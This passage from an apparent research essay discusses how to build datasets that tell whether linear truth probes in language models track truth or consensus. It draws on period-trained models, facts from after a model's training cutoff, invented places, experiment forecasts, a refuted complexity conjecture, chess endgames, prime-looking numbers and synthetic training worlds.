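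Claude wrote and audited the statements, so the labels for what Thucydides would have believed depend on Claude's judgment. Period documents are better evidence of belief. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test of historical language from 187 sources, including textbooks, diaries and trial records, and took almost all of the correct answers directly from those texts. A dataset builder could find statements people believed at the time in the same way. As they note, published writing over-represents the elite, so the reference population would be writers rather than everyone alive at the time.

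### What role-play changed

Sturgeon and colleagues then had the models adopt the characters, using prompts, biographical questions and answers, or further training. They scaled the truth scores so that plain false statements average 0 and plain true ones average 1. Training on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of era-believed statements by only 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen. A more intensive procedure called Open Character Training raised them by 0.124 and 0.089.

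The probe could detect bigger changes. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice, which is known to make models misbehave well beyond medicine, the probe's scores for falsehoods that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The models' behaviour also suggests that ordinary role-play was shallow. After training on in-character answers, Llama stood by 64.9% of era-true claims when challenged, but only 14.2% of era-believed ones.

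However, role-play did open a gap between the two groups of falsehoods. With a character prompt, the raw probe scores of era-believed statements at layer 56 rose by 0.86 points relative to those of era-false ones, and the gap was positive for all 15 characters. Sturgeon and colleagues call this a small selective shift, but it is about 60% of the 1.38-point gap between era-true and era-false statements without a character, although the two figures may come from different layers. A truth probe that doesn't respond to an era's beliefs in a neutral setting may therefore respond to them when the prompt makes that era relevant.

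### One sentence, two bodies of text

Using two models makes it possible to change the consensus without changing the sentence. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea for decades. According to Scientific American's *Alfred Wegener and the Hypothesis of Continental Drift*, recognition came only with new evidence in the 1960s. "The continents have never moved" is therefore a false statement that most geologists accepted in 1930 and reject today. (A careful builder would write "moved sideways", since many geologists of the time thought that land could rise and sink.)

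Suppose a researcher gives this sentence to a modern model and to a period model, which is a model trained only on text written before a chosen date. With a cutoff of 1930, the possibilities are:

| What the probe tracks | Score in the period model | Score in the modern model |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Low | Low |
| Consensus in the training text | High | Low |
| The model's own best estimate | Depends on the evidence in the old text | Low |

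Both models receive the same sentence, so its length, topic or use of "never" cannot by itself explain a difference. The period model's training data also contains no modern textbooks from which it could have learned that fixed continents are a discarded theory.

The last row of the table limits what the comparison can show. If the probe gives the sentence a high score in the period model, it may be tracking consensus or correctly detecting that the model has learned the error. A low score would be much more informative, because it would mean that the probe had recovered a truth that most writers of the period rejected. That is possible only if the old text contained enough evidence for that truth. Wegener's arguments from matching coastlines and fossils were in print well before 1930, so the continents are a reasonable test for a model with that cutoff, but a poor one for a model trained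 on English text up to 1913, which would contain almost nothing about drift.

Each model needs its own probe, because the activations of one model don't correspond to those of another. The researcher can then put both sets of scores on the 0-to-1 scale described above and use falsehoods that neither period accepted as a baseline:

consensus effect = (*P*₁ − *M*₁) − (*P*₀ − *M*₀)

Here *P* and *M* are average scores in the period and modern models, 1 marks claims whose acceptance changed, and 0 marks falsehoods that people rejected in both periods. Suppose the statement about continents scores 0.7 in the period model and 0.2 in the modern one, while "Africa is smaller than Iceland" scores 0.3 and 0.1. The effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Without the baseline, a researcher would report 0.5, although 0.2 of that may arise only because the period model is worse at telling true from false.

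The set also needs truths that used to be unpopular, such as "Africa and South America were once joined", and a baseline of truths that both periods accepted. If consensus drives the scores, the once-unpopular truths should score lower relative to that baseline in the period model. If they score higher too, the period model's probe probably just gives high scores to sentences about geology.

The plain statements that train the probes must have the same truth value in both periods. Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons meet this condition, but their city statements need checking. "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" is a bad training example for a model with a 1913 cutoff, because Baghdad then belonged to the Ottoman Empire.

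### Talkie and TypewriterLM

The largest period model described so far is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. They offer the twin on Hugging Face, under the account talkie-lm, for controlled comparisons of old and modern models.

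*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model with an earlier cutoff, trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. The corpus contains 54 billion tokens, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's library, and training repeated it about two and a half times. Luo and colleagues released both the corpus and the model, so a researcher can count how many passages in the corpus endorse a claim.

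Those counts matter because a corpus's cutoff date doesn't determine which view most of its text supports. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from the nineteenth century, so a theory that scientists had abandoned by 1890 could still have majority support in the corpus. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), in which 240 people talked to Talkie or to a modern chatbot, also warns that a period model's answers don't establish what the population of the time believed.

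*Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) contains the closest existing experiment to the one proposed here. It gives the same historical texts to versions of ChronoGPT, a family of models with different training cutoffs, and trains probes on the activations to predict the year of a person's death rather than truth. On 76 texts from 2007, the average error was 1.72 for the version with a 2007 cutoff and 1.51 for the 2024 version, which might have learned of the deaths from later text. On 184 texts from 2014, the 2024 version did slightly worse than the 2014 one. The probes used only the first 16 tokens of each text, which may explain why later knowledge made little consistent difference.

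### Differences in skill and style

Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a period model only in its cutoff. Even Talkie's twin, which matches it in size and computation, learned from web pages instead of scanned books and newspapers. Scanning adds errors, and Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same text. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts, which a period model isn't supposed to learn.

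Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests, and removing the questions that would make no sense in 1930 only halves the gap. The two are similar in basic language understanding and numeracy, so number comparisons may be a fairer basis for their probes than facts about the world.

Period models can also recall few facts, at least when someone asks for them directly. Luo and colleagues asked several models about historical events and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some accurate detail that wasn't in the question. For events before the cutoff, the scores were as follows:

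| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 2.9% | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM, better of two tuned versions | 0.9% | 6.2% |

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to answer requests. Talkie's jump after this training suggests that the untuned model had stored many facts it couldn't produce when asked, and a probe might still find them in its activations. But Talkie's tuning included practice conversations with Claude, so some of the knowledge may have come from Claude. The untuned versions are the safer choice, since probing doesn't require a model that can chat.

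Even when two models read the same sentence, its style can distort the comparison, because modern prose is familiar to only one of them. Luo and colleagues measured this with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They had Claude rewrite 2,048 items in old-fashioned prose. Accuracy fell from 66.2% to 54.0% for the modern model Qwen3-4B and rose from 36.2% to 40.0% for TypewriterLM. Talkie's score barely changed.

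Talkie and its twin do differ on authentic period text, though. Underwood and colleagues scored models by whether they gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones:

| Task | Talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in period text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Choosing a passage that fits a given historical setting | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

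They attribute modern models' low scores on the longer answers to style, since a modern-sounding wrong answer can look more probable than an authentic right one. Truth probes could have the same weakness. A sensible control is to write every statement in both 1920s and modern prose, and give both versions to both models. If the consensus effect is about the same in each version, style is unlikely to be the cause.

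### Later knowledge in old models

Period models are meant to be trained only on text from before their cutoff, but some later text gets through the filters. When asked who was US president in 1936, a version of Talkie correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who first won the presidency in 1932, and listed laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues say such leakage commonly comes from modern documents with the wrong date and from old books with later introductions or footnotes.

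Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to a third source, misdated volumes of long-running series. The model could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The library catalogue sometimes gave the year a series started instead of the year a volume appeared, so later volumes of series that began before 1913 passed the date filter. The likely source for Czechoslovakia is *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a geological series that began in 1882. Later volumes of scientific series like this could also introduce newer views about the continents.

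Leakage seems rare when measured by recall. On a looser standard that requires some correct detail but not the year, the tuned version of Talkie recalled 53.3% of events from before its cutoff and 0.9% of the 1,025 events after it, or about nine. TypewriterLM's highest figures were 20.5% before its cutoff and 0.6% after, from different tuned versions. These tests cover famous events rather than scientific ideas, and a model that recalls few facts will also reveal few leaks.

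Even a small leak of later text could be misleading here because it favors the result researchers most hope to find. If a few pages about plate tectonics get into a period model's training data, its probe may give "The continents have never moved" a low score, and a researcher could conclude that the probe had found a truth that people at the time rejected. Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 doesn't avoid the problem, since Yakura and colleagues note that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge. With TypewriterLM, a researcher can search the corpus for terms that nobody used before 1913, such as "sea-floor spreading", and drop any claim that the later text discusses.

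Style and skill would be easier to control with models from one family that have different cutoffs but the same kind of sources. Luo and colleagues cite Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In 1913 many astronomers accepted the claim "No star lies outside the Milky Way", but by 1946 almost none did. This claim could be tested on the family's earliest and latest models. The later model would have more text about the discovery of other galaxies, but it would share most of its older sources with the earlier one.

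## What can facts that no training text contains show?

A period model lacks everything written after a chosen date, but every model's training text has gaps. That text ends before some events happen, and nobody has written down the answers to most arithmetic problems. If a probe ranks true statements above false ones where no text gives the answer, it can't be following what people have written about the question. A test on famous misconceptions seldom rules that out, because the probe could be following the many articles that debunk them.

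A probe can find an answer in a model's activations only if the answer appeared in the training text or the model can infer it. A dataset builder therefore needs facts that are missing from the training text but follow from other things the model has learned.

A good score on facts that no training text contains doesn't always show that a probe tracks truth rather than consensus. A model trained on human writing may be able to predict how people would answer a question that nobody has asked yet, much as the human simulator does for a new video of the vault. A probe that picks up this prediction will be right whenever people would guess right, so the builder still needs statements that most people would get wrong.

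### Cutoff dates

News is the obvious source of facts that are missing from a model's training data, but it is hard to find out where that data ends. Developers' published cutoff dates don't all mean the same thing. *FinCutBench* (2026), which tests models on dated financial facts, compares the date at which each model's knowledge runs out with the dates its developer gives. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data. The benchmark also put the limit of the model's knowledge at February 2025. A researcher who relied on that measurement and wrote test statements about April 2025 would be using events that may well appear in the training data.

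The gap can be larger. *LLMLagBench* (2025) gives three dates for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b:

| Source of the date | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2024 |
| Test of the model's factual knowledge | September 2023 |
| The model's own answer when asked | September 2021 |

*LLMLagBench* suggests that the training data may include some text up to mid-2024, even though the model's reliable knowledge ends much earlier. Someone who only wants dependable answers can go by the earlier date, but someone who needs facts the model has never encountered has to go by the last date on which any text could have entered the data, because a single article is enough to expose the model to a fact.

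Another method measures a model's perplexity on versions of the same documents from different months. The month with the lowest relative perplexity is the effective cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced this approach, and *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied it to five more models. The method identifies the month whose text the model fits best, but the training data may still include later text.

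The safest limit is the model's release date, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls a strict upper bound. The main exception is a system prompt that the developer updates with later information. This hardly matters for probing, because the researcher needs a model with public weights and can choose the prompt. The release date is also the only firm date for some of these models. *FinCutBench* found no overall training cutoff for the four Qwen models it tested or for the latest update to DeepSeek V4.1.

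An older model is therefore an advantage. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B in July 2024, so more than two years of events are certainly missing from its training data.

Telling a newer model to ignore what it has learned since some date is a poor substitute. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 900 historical events that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could date correctly. They told the model to act as if its knowledge stopped at or before the year of the event, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. With a basic instruction, it correctly answered "No" 72% of the time. Their best prompt, which made the model restate the cutoff and recall relevant earlier facts first, raised this to 89.5%. Even a perfect score would show only that the model's answers had changed. The information would still be in its weights, where a probe might find traces of it.

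### A two-stage check

A model can sometimes use older information to judge statements about an event that happened after its training cutoff. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, checked for this in two stages. They tested whether a briefing on common persuasion tactics would help people and models judge unfamiliar claims. Their main model was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023.

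Guo and colleagues began with 20 topics from later news and asked the model when each event had happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of the event and which facts it could recall. Its answers indicated earlier knowledge of 12 topics, such as climate change and conspiracy theories about 5G, so they dropped these from the main experiment. The remaining eight included the Paris Olympics and the collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge.

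GPT-4o then wrote false claims about the eight events, and GPT-4o-mini judged each claim and named the basis for its judgement. The main experiment used 240 of them:

| Basis the model reported | False claims |
|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 108 |
| General knowledge of the topic | 122 |
| Resemblance to a familiar conspiracy theory | 9 |
| Specific facts it recalled | 1 |

Even without any information about the event, a model could refute about half of the claims that passed the event check. For example, it doesn't need to have been trained on text about the 2024 World Economic Forum to reject the claim that the forum implants microchips in people.

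These 122 claims suit a probe dataset in that they are new and the model can work out that they are false, but most people can work that out too. Guo and colleagues had 749 US adults rate a sample of the claims from 1 to 7 for believability. Participants who received no briefing gave true claims an average of 5.08 and false ones 3.03, so truth and consensus probably agree on most of the claims. There may be exceptions, which the ratings could help identify because about 187 people rated each of the 80 claims in the sample. But participants rated the claims in July 2026, around two years after most of the events, so the ratings partly reflect news that the model was not trained on.

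The check has weaknesses that matter more for probing than for the original study. Both stages rely on the model's self-reports, but its activations can encode information that its answers leave out. The true claims didn't go through the second stage, and several state facts from well before the cutoff. For example, the Heritage Foundation set up Project 2025 in 2022 and first published its "Mandate for Leadership" in 1981.

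A "no basis" answer is weak evidence that an event is missing from a model's training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a training cutoff of January 2025, after most of the events, yet it gave that answer for 105 of the false claims, almost as many as GPT-4o-mini. Guo and colleagues point out that training data can cover an event and still give a model no basis for judging an invented claim about it, because that claim never circulated.

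The same experiment also shows how well a model can separate true claims from baseless ones by guessing. On the 108 claims with no basis and the 40 true ones, GPT-4o-mini's believability ratings had an AUROC of 0.60, which rose to 0.78 after the full briefing. The briefing described persuasion tactics and warned that using them doesn't make a claim false, but gave no facts about the events. A probe that scored 0.78 on these claims might therefore be responding only to the same tactics.

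Making each false statement by changing one detail in a true one would remove most such cues. For example, "Six" could become "Nine" in "Six members of a maintenance crew died when the bridge collapsed". A model that wasn't trained on the news has almost no information about which version is true, so a probe that scores well above 0.50 on many such pairs probably indicates a leak. These pairs are therefore a good test of the cutoff, but useless for separating truth from consensus.

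### Facts that changed after the cutoff

Facts that changed after the training cutoff provide a different control. In July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces and centrally run cities into 34. Llama-3.1-8B's training data predates the merger, so any probe that works should score "Vietnam has 63 provinces and centrally run cities" higher than the same sentence with 34. This holds whether the probe tracks consensus in the training text or the model's best estimate of the truth. The control therefore can't distinguish between the two, but it can reveal other problems with the experiment.

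A number that was never right, such as 41, is a useful comparison. For a model that has read nothing about the reform, 34 and 41 are both wrong. If 34 consistently scores higher than numbers like 41, later text may have leaked into the training data, or people may have discussed the plan before it took effect. But 34 could also sound more natural for some other reason, so the control needs a few dozen facts that changed, rather than one country.

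A model that gives the old answer may still have information about the new one. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built from the Vietnamese reform, found that this is true of many models when they are asked plain questions. On one group of questions about merged units, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time when the prompt contained no date. Some of the others switched to the new answer more often when the prompt gave a date after the reform. To test whether a model has the new information, a researcher should therefore also ask a question that names the reform.

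Models' answers can also lag behind their training cutoffs. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested two sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 18 recurring facts, each phrased three ways. Some answers had once been correct but were already out of date by the model's cutoff of about 2023. A dataset builder should first check that the model gives the latest answer from before its cutoff, because otherwise the control compares two answers that the model wouldn't give.

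The *ViAdminShift* result suggests another use for facts that changed shortly *before* the cutoff. Suppose a model's training data covers the Vietnamese reform but mostly describes the old provinces, so the true answer is far less frequent than the outdated one. If a probe trained on plain facts scores the new answer higher, it isn't just tracking which answer is more common. Such a fact resembles a myth that most of the text repeats, except that official records give it an exact date and an undisputed truth label. However, the old passages were correct when people wrote them, so the test separates truth from frequency but not from mistaken belief. Each test sentence should also include a date, since "Vietnam has 63 provinces" may otherwise read as a true statement about the past.

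### Places that do not exist

A probe can produce a confident score even when the model has no information about a statement. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested this with sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago." They generated the names with a program that imitates the letter patterns of real ones, then removed any found in a geographical database or a web search. No text records whether Staakess is in Soldovadago, so they labelled these statements "neither true nor false". They did the same with invented medicines and nouns.

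The researchers trained mass-mean probes on 16 models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using real true and false statements. They then added a calibration step that should catch unfamiliar cases. It finds one range of scores that covers about 90% of the real true statements and another that covers about 90% of the real false ones. If a new statement's score falls in both ranges or outside both, the probe labels it "neither".

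On the real cities, the probes for the four models below labelled 88–90% of true statements and 92–93% of false ones correctly. Their verdicts on the invented cities were very different:

| Model | Labelled true | Labelled false | Labelled neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| Gemma-7B | 4% | 79% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | 38% | 59% | 3% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 34% | 23% | 42% |

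A dataset of facts the model has never read should always include the corresponding falsehoods. If a probe on Gemma-2-9B-it labels 79% of surprising truths from after the model's cutoff "true", that figure alone doesn't show that the probe detects truth, because it might label 79% of the falsehoods "true" as well. AUROC is less misleading here, since it stays near 0.50 if the probe gives high scores to everything unfamiliar. The dataset should also include some invented names in the same template, to show how the probe scores statements the model has no information about.

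Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained a probe that has "neither" as a third option and uses the activations at every token instead of only the last. It generalised much better. After training on word definitions in Gemma-2-9B-it, the probe had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.96 on the city statements and 0.69 on the medical ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Running such a probe before a divergence test would be useful, because researchers could set aside the statements it labels "neither". However, the probe may have learned to recognise made-up names rather than missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented statements need further validation and suggest using facts from after the model's training cutoff. The Baltimore bridge collapse would be a good test, because the bridge's name is familiar and only the event is new. If the probe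 labels "Nine members of a maintenance crew died when the bridge collapsed" as "neither" in a model from 2023, it has learned to recognise more than made-up names.

### Forecasts of new experiments

A bridge collapse is almost impossible to predict, but some new facts can be forecast from old ones. Experimental results are a promising case, since a model may have been trained on a lot of text about similar studies but none about the new one.

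BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether language models and human experts can tell the real abstract of a neuroscience study from a version with altered results. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for the 171 experts. The studies had already appeared in a journal, so researchers need to check whether each model's training data included them.

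Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues avoided this problem in another 2024 study, which used GPT-4 to predict the effects of 70 survey experiments on US adults. Its predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. For unpublished experiments that could not have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90. This is strong evidence that a model can work out facts it has never read. However, the evidence comes from the model's outputs, and a probe applied to a single sentence may not detect a forecast that takes several prompts to extract.

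An experiment with two groups is easy to turn into a pair of opposite statements. For example, swapping the letters in "Average support for the policy was higher in group A than in group B" reverses its meaning without changing any other words. The majority forecast provides the consensus label, and the experiment's result provides the truth label. The two labels differ on items where most forecasters chose the wrong group.

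Those items also guard against a probe that guesses from base rates. Researchers usually test messages they expect to work, so a probe could do well overall by favouring the group that read the message. Human forecasters probably rely on the same rule, so it will often fail on the items they get wrong, and a probe that uses it should score below 0.50 on those items.

However, a panel's majority can be wrong by chance, even when most experts would get the item right. Suppose nine experts judge each item, and each independently has a 63.4% chance of being right. The majority would then be wrong on about 20% of the items. Another nine experts would get most of those items right, so the builder would have labelled many statements as cases where truth and consensus diverge when they actually agree. A larger panel solves this. With 100 forecasters, a 65 to 35 majority against the true answer is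 very unlikely to be a sampling accident.

Recording the model's own forecasts is also important. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how stable such forecasts are, using 500 pairs of conditions from Ashokkumar and colleagues' collection of experiments. They gave each model 16 prompts for every pair. Some asked for the probability that one condition would have the higher average, and others asked for a decision that depended on it, such as which condition to study further.

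For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of a model's answers predicted its other answers well, in this subject and two others. Asking a capable model for a probability was a relatively good way to measure that number, so a builder can easily label each item with the model's forecast. But Smolin and Wilder found that forecasts changed meaningfully as a model reasoned, so the activations at the end of the experiment's description may encode a different forecast from the one the model eventually gives.

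The most useful items are those that the model gets right and people get wrong, but there may be few of them. Suppose people are wrong about 60 of 300 experiments and the model is right about 20 of those 60. A probe that guesses would prefer the true sentence on about half of the 20, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The model would also have gotten some of the 20 right by luck. As with misconceptions, a probe could get all 20 right by following the model's own answer, so the test should also include the 40 that the model gets wrong.

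### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Forecasters can usually check an experiment's result within months. In mathematics, experts have held opinions on some questions for decades before anyone could settle them, and AI has recently settled several of these. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) looks like an ideal case because many computer scientists relied on it and it turned out to be false.

The hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. It has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The task is to find out whether any assignment of values satisfies every condition. Trying all assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to ETH, no algorithm can do fundamentally better, which means that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least

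2^(*cn*)

steps on the hardest cases as *n* grows.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted this by finding a faster algorithm. Lance Fortnow discussed the result in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog *Computational Complexity* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). According to Aaronson (2026), the number of steps grows roughly like

exp(*n*/√log *n*).

The exponent is *n* divided by a quantity that grows without bound, so it eventually falls below *cn* for any positive constant *c*. The divisor grows very slowly. For a million variables it is only about 3.7, if we use natural logarithms and ignore constant factors.

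"The Exponential Time Hypothesis is true" is therefore false, and no model released before October 2026 can have been trained on the refutation. It is harder to say how many experts believed the hypothesis, because no poll on ETH seems to exist. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces the personal estimates of Ryan Williams, a leading theorist, who gave ETH a 70% chance of being true.

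Hemaspaandra and Gasarch report in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* that 109 of 124 respondents (88%) to the 2019 poll accepted P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. ETH implies P ≠ NP, because 3-SAT would be easy to solve if P equalled NP. So at most 88% of these respondents could consistently have accepted ETH, but the poll provides no lower limit.

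Even the 88% may partly reflect how the poll was conducted. In 2002, only 61% chose P ≠ NP and 22% said they didn't know. By 2019 the poll had moved from email to an online form, and nobody said they didn't know. Gasarch, who ran the polls, wasn't sure whether the field had matured or the online form had discouraged unusual replies.

A stronger version of the hypothesis, SETH, is even less suitable because there is no consensus for the truth to contradict. SETH is roughly the claim that no algorithm can improve much on 2ⁿ steps for more general versions of the problem. If ETH is false, so is SETH. Williams gave SETH only a 25% chance of being true, and told Quanta Magazine (2015) that "there isn't a consensus" on it.

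The larger problem is that hardly any model could work out the answer. It took one of the most advanced AI systems to find the algorithm, and a much smaller open model can't rediscover it while processing one sentence. As with "The continents have never moved" in a period model, a high score would fit both a probe that tracks expert opinion and a truth probe on a model that has learned the error. A low score would be more surprising, but a probe that guesses would also give a low score half the time.

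Newly settled conjectures would be more useful if someone measured expert opinion in advance. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, and polls already give it a consensus label, though it has no truth label yet. Similar polls on a few hundred smaller conjectures would cost little, and AI may settle many of them. The dataset builder would have to test a model trained before the answers appeared, because for a model trained on the answers, a refuted conjecture is like any other abandoned belief. The builder would also have to concentrate on conjectures with short solutions.

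### Chess endgames

Chess endgames provide more items, and their labels are certain. A computer can solve positions with few pieces by working backwards from every checkmate to find whether one side can force a win. These computations have contradicted human theory. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a lone knight seemed to hold out against two bishops, and chess authors regarded it as a draw for more than a century. In 1983 Ken Thompson's computer analysis showed that the bishops win from almost every position, though it can take 66 moves to win the knight or give checkmate.

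The general fact that two bishops can usually beat a knight is now in chess books and all over the web, just as corrections of famous myths are. But no text discusses more than a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of ways to place two kings, two bishops and a knight on a board. A dataset builder can pick positions at random, look up the result and write "White can force a win" for each.

This conflicts with the requirement that the model be able to work out the answer. A language model can't search through 60 moves in the time it takes to process a sentence, but it can guess that the bishops win, which is nearly always right. A probe could therefore score highly by using a general rule from chess books, with no information about the position. The builder would need equal numbers of wins and draws, matched on obvious features such as whether a piece is under attack, and should prefer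 positions that take only two or three moves to resolve. Nobody has recorded a consensus on these positions, so strong players would also have to judge them, and they may get most of the short ones right.

### Numbers that look prime

Arithmetic makes it easier to control the difficulty. Many people would take 91 for a prime number, although it is 7 × 13, and 221 looks prime but is 13 × 17. People without a calculator tend to check whether a number is even, ends in 5 or has digits that add up to a multiple of 3. A number that passes these checks looks prime whether it is or not. Assuming that a survey confirms this, two neighbouring numbers fill all four cells:

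| | Most people believe it | Most people disbelieve it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "20,411 is prime." | "20,413 is composite." |
| False | "20,413 is prime." | "20,411 is composite." |

20,413 is 137 × 149, and 20,411 is prime. Number theorists would get both right after a short calculation, so consensus here means the first impression of ordinary adults.

In the diverging cells, the true statement always contains the word "composite", just as the true statement in negated myths always contains "not". One fix would be to find primes that people mistake for composite numbers, perhaps ones with a conspicuous pattern such as 333,667. A simpler comparison uses only the left column, where both sentences contain the word "prime" and people who can't tell the numbers apart believe them equally. If a probe reliably ranks the true sentences higher, neither consensus nor wording can explain the difference.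 This would show that the probe responds to truth, but not how strongly it responds to consensus.

Base rates matter here too. Near a large number *N*, about one number in ln *N* is prime. Only 8 in every 30 numbers have no factor of 2, 3 or 5, and all primes greater than 5 are among them. The chance that a prime-looking number is really prime is therefore about

(1/ln *N*) / (8/30) = 3.75/ln *N*.

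Around 20,000, about 38% of the numbers that aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 are prime. If a dataset builder chose from these numbers at random, a probe that classified them all as composite would be right 62% of the time. The builder can remove this advantage by including as many primes as composites, with the same lengths and last digits.

Test statements are plentiful, and with 1,000 true and 1,000 false ones, the standard error of a guessing probe's AUROC is only about 0.013. Leakage is a bigger concern, because the web contains tables of primes and factors. OLMo3's training data is public, so a researcher can search it for each number and drop those that appear with their factors. Larger numbers are less likely to appear in such tables, but they are also harder to factorise.

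The builder can adjust the difficulty by changing the size of the smallest prime factor. The number 20,419 looks about as prime as 20,413, but it is 7 × 2,917, and a model may be able to detect a factor of 7 when it can't detect one of 137. Asking the model for an immediate answer, without written working, shows roughly where its ability ends. If the model does better than chance on multiples of 7 but the probe stays at 0.50, the model has information that the probe misses. If both are at chance on products like 137 × 149, the probe probably fails only because the model can't compute the answer.

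## What can be learned from synthetic worlds built for the purpose?

A synthetic world is a set of made-up facts and documents, and a model trained only on those documents has no other information about the facts. The experimenter decides what is true, who states it and how often, so there is no need to look up the truth or survey the public. Truth and majority opinion can vary independently, because the same sentence can appear in 30% or 90% of the documents on a subject with no change in its wording, topic or famous names.

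The drawback of synthetic worlds is that the experimenter decides what counts as "true". A model can learn the difference between true and false only if that difference leaves some trace in the text, and the studies below differ mainly in the trace they provide.

### Reliable and unreliable speakers

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, asked how a model could learn to separate true from false text without labels. They proposed that truthful writers resemble one another, and called the features such a group shares a persona. They tested the idea on invented arithmetic, in which each training example names a speaker and gives an equation:

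speaker | *x* op *y* = *z*

Here "op" is an invented operator with two readings. In the probing experiment, each reading adds its own constant to *x* + *y*. If the constants are 12 and 45, then "3 op 5" is 20 under one reading and 53 under the other. The reading that counts as true is chosen at random.

In one world, speakers A and B use the true reading at least 80% of the time on every operator, while C and D use it at most 20% of the time. In the other world, each of the four speakers is truthful on a different set of operators, so no group is reliable on every operator.

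Joshi and colleagues trained small four-layer models on both worlds, with 8 to 20 operators. They fitted a linear probe to the activations at the equals sign to predict whether the model was about to give a true answer. They trained the probe on half the operators and tested it on the other half. For every number of operators, the probe scored higher in the world where reliable speakers formed a group. Its scores in that world also varied less between runs.

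This fits the persona hypothesis, but a probe could get the same result just by detecting the speaker's name. In the first world, A and B nearly always give true answers and C and D nearly always give false ones, regardless of the operator. All four speakers appear in both the training and test examples, so a probe that learns the names will also succeed on new operators.

The labels in that world are also interchangeable. If the experimenter swapped "true" and "false" for every operator, C and D would become the reliable speakers, but the training text would stay the same. The model can learn from the text that there are two camps, but not which one is right.

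The true reading is also less common in the second world. It appears in about half of the equations in the first world but only about (0.9 + 3 × 0.1)/4 = 30% in the second, where at most one of the four speakers is truthful on any operator. Either this difference or the missing group could have lowered the probe's score.

A follow-up experiment avoids the problem with names. It adds four speakers who appear with only three of the four operators, and checks which reading the model uses for them on the fourth. When the training speakers included a reliable group, the model extended a truthful speaker's habit to the fourth operator. Without such a group, it gave false answers for the most truthful of the new speakers, because the most similar speaker in the training data was wrong about that operator.

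Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the model's activations contained the answers themselves. They trained one probe to predict the true answer and another to predict the false one, using only the first digit where the two differ. For the least truthful of the new speakers, the first probe was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a control probe that predicted the answer to an unrelated operation. The activations therefore contained the true answer even when the speaker would probably have given the false one. The second probe was right 96.4% of the time for the same speaker, so the activations also contained the false answer, and finding both doesn't show which one is true.

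### Neighbouring claims that share a truth value

The toy world that Ravfogel and colleagues built has no speakers. Each example contains two subjects and two attributes, in the order

*x* *y* *x′* *y′*

such as "France Paris Spain Madrid". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the generator replaces both with attributes drawn at random, as in "France Rome Spain Oslo". The first pair therefore shows whether to trust the second.

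A model that predicts the next word benefits from using this clue. If the number of possible attributes is very large, inferring whether an example is true reduces the average error in predicting *y′* by

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

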